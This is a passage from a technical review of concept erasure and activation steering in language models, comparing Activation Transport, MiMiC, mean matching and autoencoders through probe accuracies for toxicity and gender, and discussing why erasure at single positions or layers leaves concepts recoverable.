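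Two of the autoencoder's results are hard to reconcile. On BERT, a profession classifier trained on the codes was right at most 77% of the time, even with the weakest penalty. When the decoder received the same gender for every biography, a classifier trained on its output was right 80.0% of the time. With gender held constant, the decoder's output depends only on the code, so it cannot contain more information about the profession than the code does. Either the two tests used differently trained autoencoders, or the first classifier missed some of the profession information in the code. If it did, a similar classifier may also have missed some of the gender information.

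### Steering with transport maps

Researchers have used optimal transport more directly for activation steering. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduce Activation Transport, which moves activations from one class toward another, for example from toxic to non-toxic text. They fit it on a few hundred sentences. Because transport is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they treat each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem and allow only affine maps.

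For each coordinate, the method averages the values over the tokens of each sentence, sorts the averages in both classes and pairs them by rank. It then fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares. If a_i and b_i are the sorted values and ā and b̄ their means, the map is

T(a) = b̄ + ω(a − ā), with ω = Σ(a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / Σ(a_i − ā)².

With the values 1, 2, 6 in one class and 3, 5, 7 in the other, the fitted slope ω is 10/14, or 0.71. The map sends 1, 2 and 6 to 3.57, 4.29 and 7.14, while exact transport sends them to 3, 5 and 7. For normal distributions, the optimal slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, which is 0.76 here. The fitted slope equals this ratio times the correlation between the sorted samples, so it is slightly too small unless the two classes have the same shape.

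Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier steering methods amount to adding a constant to each coordinate. Adding a constant is optimal if the two classes have equal spreads, but they found different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B. When removing a concept, they leave an activation unchanged if it lies outside the range seen in the training sample, because the fitted line is unreliable there.

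An edit in one layer changes the input to the next, so Activation Transport fits the maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting each new one. This worked better than fitting all layers at once. A strength setting between 0 and 1 moves activations part of the way, as in partial transport.

To test the method on toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues gave the models 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text. A classifier judged the continuations, and a second language model rated them independently. As measured by the classifier, toxicity fell by a factor of up to 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and up to 4.3 on Llama3-8B, with little effect on fluency or on a test of general knowledge. They also steered image generators toward styles such as watercolour or anime, using the strength setting to control how far the style changed.

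These results show that the model's behaviour changed, which can happen without erasing the concept. Activation Transport applies the same map to every input, toxic or not. Since every fitted slope is positive, the map is invertible, and only the rule about unusual values can lose information. A newly trained probe should therefore detect toxicity almost as well as before. The model behaves differently because its later layers are unchanged and process the moved activations as they would less toxic ones.

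Even if we applied the map only to toxic inputs, it would not fully match the two classes, because it ignores correlations between coordinates, as column-wise repair does in fairness.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* measures both effects on the same edits. The activations come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and the concept is whether the prompt is toxic. Activation addition and mean matching both add a constant. MiMiC, from Singh and colleagues, matches the mean and covariance, and is the optimal map between two normal distributions. In the table, the old probe was trained on unedited activations and then frozen, while the new probe was trained on the edited ones.

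| Edit | Toxic prompts that the old probe calls non-toxic | Accuracy of the new probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% |
| Mean matching | 79.5% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC | 93.7% | 71.3% |
| Autoencoder | 92.9% | 77.1% |

After activation addition, the old probe was wrong almost every time, but a new probe trained on the edited activations made no mistakes. Its accuracy was higher than on unedited activations, which can happen only if the edit depended on the label. The edit backfired because the new probe learned to recognise the shift itself.

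A probe detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after MiMiC's edit, about what the topic of the prompt alone allows (71.4%), so MiMiC appears to hide toxicity best. But MiMiC's map is invertible, and after the researchers inverted it, a new probe reached 84.9%. They present this as an attack by someone who knows the map. However, an invertible map preserves all information, so the toxicity was still readable in the edited activations and the first probe missed it. The autoencoder's map has no inverse, so the same check can't show whether its 77.1% accuracy also underestimates how readable toxicity is.

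Results for gender on Llama-2-7B were similar. After activation addition, the model's output favored words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases, and a new probe identified the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% without an edit. MiMiC changed the favored gender in 90.2% of cases and raised the new probe's accuracy to 89.1%. Only the autoencoder lowered the probe's accuracy, to 63.3%, but it also lowered profession accuracy by 6.7 points.

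Matching covariances also lowered the accuracy of a frozen profession classifier. When the researchers moved BERT activations of women onto those of men, the classifier was right 78.2% of the time with mean matching and 74.0% with MiMiC, which matches covariances too. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the figures were 84.2% and 78.1%. With either edit, the frozen gender probe misclassified more than 99% of the edited activations.

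MiMiC is the closest of these methods to a barycenter eraser, but it moves one class all the way onto the other. None of the four erasure papers tests an eraser that moves every class to a barycenter. Their main results report probe accuracies but not the mean squared edit, so they do not show how close any eraser comes to the smallest possible edit. The lower bound on the edit from class means and covariances would be easy to compute for the same activations, and for MANCE and LEOPARD it could be compared directly with the distance the activations moved.

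### Positions and layers

The experiments on Bias in Bios edit one vector per biography. For BERT, this is the vector for a marker placed before the text, and for most of the other models it is an average over all tokens. A running language model computes an activation for every token at every layer, so erasing gender from one vector does not erase it from the others. At each position, the attention mechanism can still use the activations at earlier positions, or at all positions in BERT.

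*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* notes that if an edit changes one position in an early layer, attention in later layers partly undoes it by reading the unedited positions. In their steering experiments, the researchers therefore edited the state just before the model predicts the next word, where no attention follows. This avoids the problem for that one prediction, but anyone who can read earlier layers or other positions can still find the original activations there.

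An eraser that edits every position but treats each one separately can still leave the concept detectable, for the same reason that column-wise repair fails. In the earlier example with two columns, only their correlation revealed gender, and a probe was right 80% of the time. Two positions can reveal gender in the same way, and a majority vote over nine such independent pairs is right 98% of the time.

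Small errors also accumulate over positions, as they do over coordinates. If the best probe for any single token is right only 52% of the time, a probe that combined 400 independent tokens with normally distributed activations would be right 84% of the time. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller, but a test on single tokens would not detect it.

Another limitation of Activation Transport is that it fits its maps to averages over a sentence, while a running model must be edited at each token. Individual tokens vary more than these averages, so matching the sentence averages of two classes does not match the distributions of their tokens or the relationships between tokens.

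Full erasure across positions requires the whole sequence of activations at a layer to be independent of the concept. If an eraser achieved this, later layers in the same pass would need no further edits, because the model computes them only from the edited sequence and they would also be independent of the concept. Erasing the concept from each layer separately may not be enough, since a probe could recover it by combining activations from several layers, even if no single layer's activations predict it.

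Matching whole sequences makes the transport problem much larger. A text of 100 tokens has 76,800 coordinates at a single layer of BERT, and the matching has to handle texts of different lengths. Distances estimated from samples already converge very slowly for one activation of 768 coordinates, and they would converge even more slowly for sequences unless the sequences vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

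During text generation, the layers below the edit process each new word using their own unedited activations of the earlier text. The concept can therefore re-enter with each new word, and the eraser has to remove it again at the edited layer. To keep the erasure full, the eraser must edit the new activation so that it and all the earlier edited activations, taken together, are independent of the concept.
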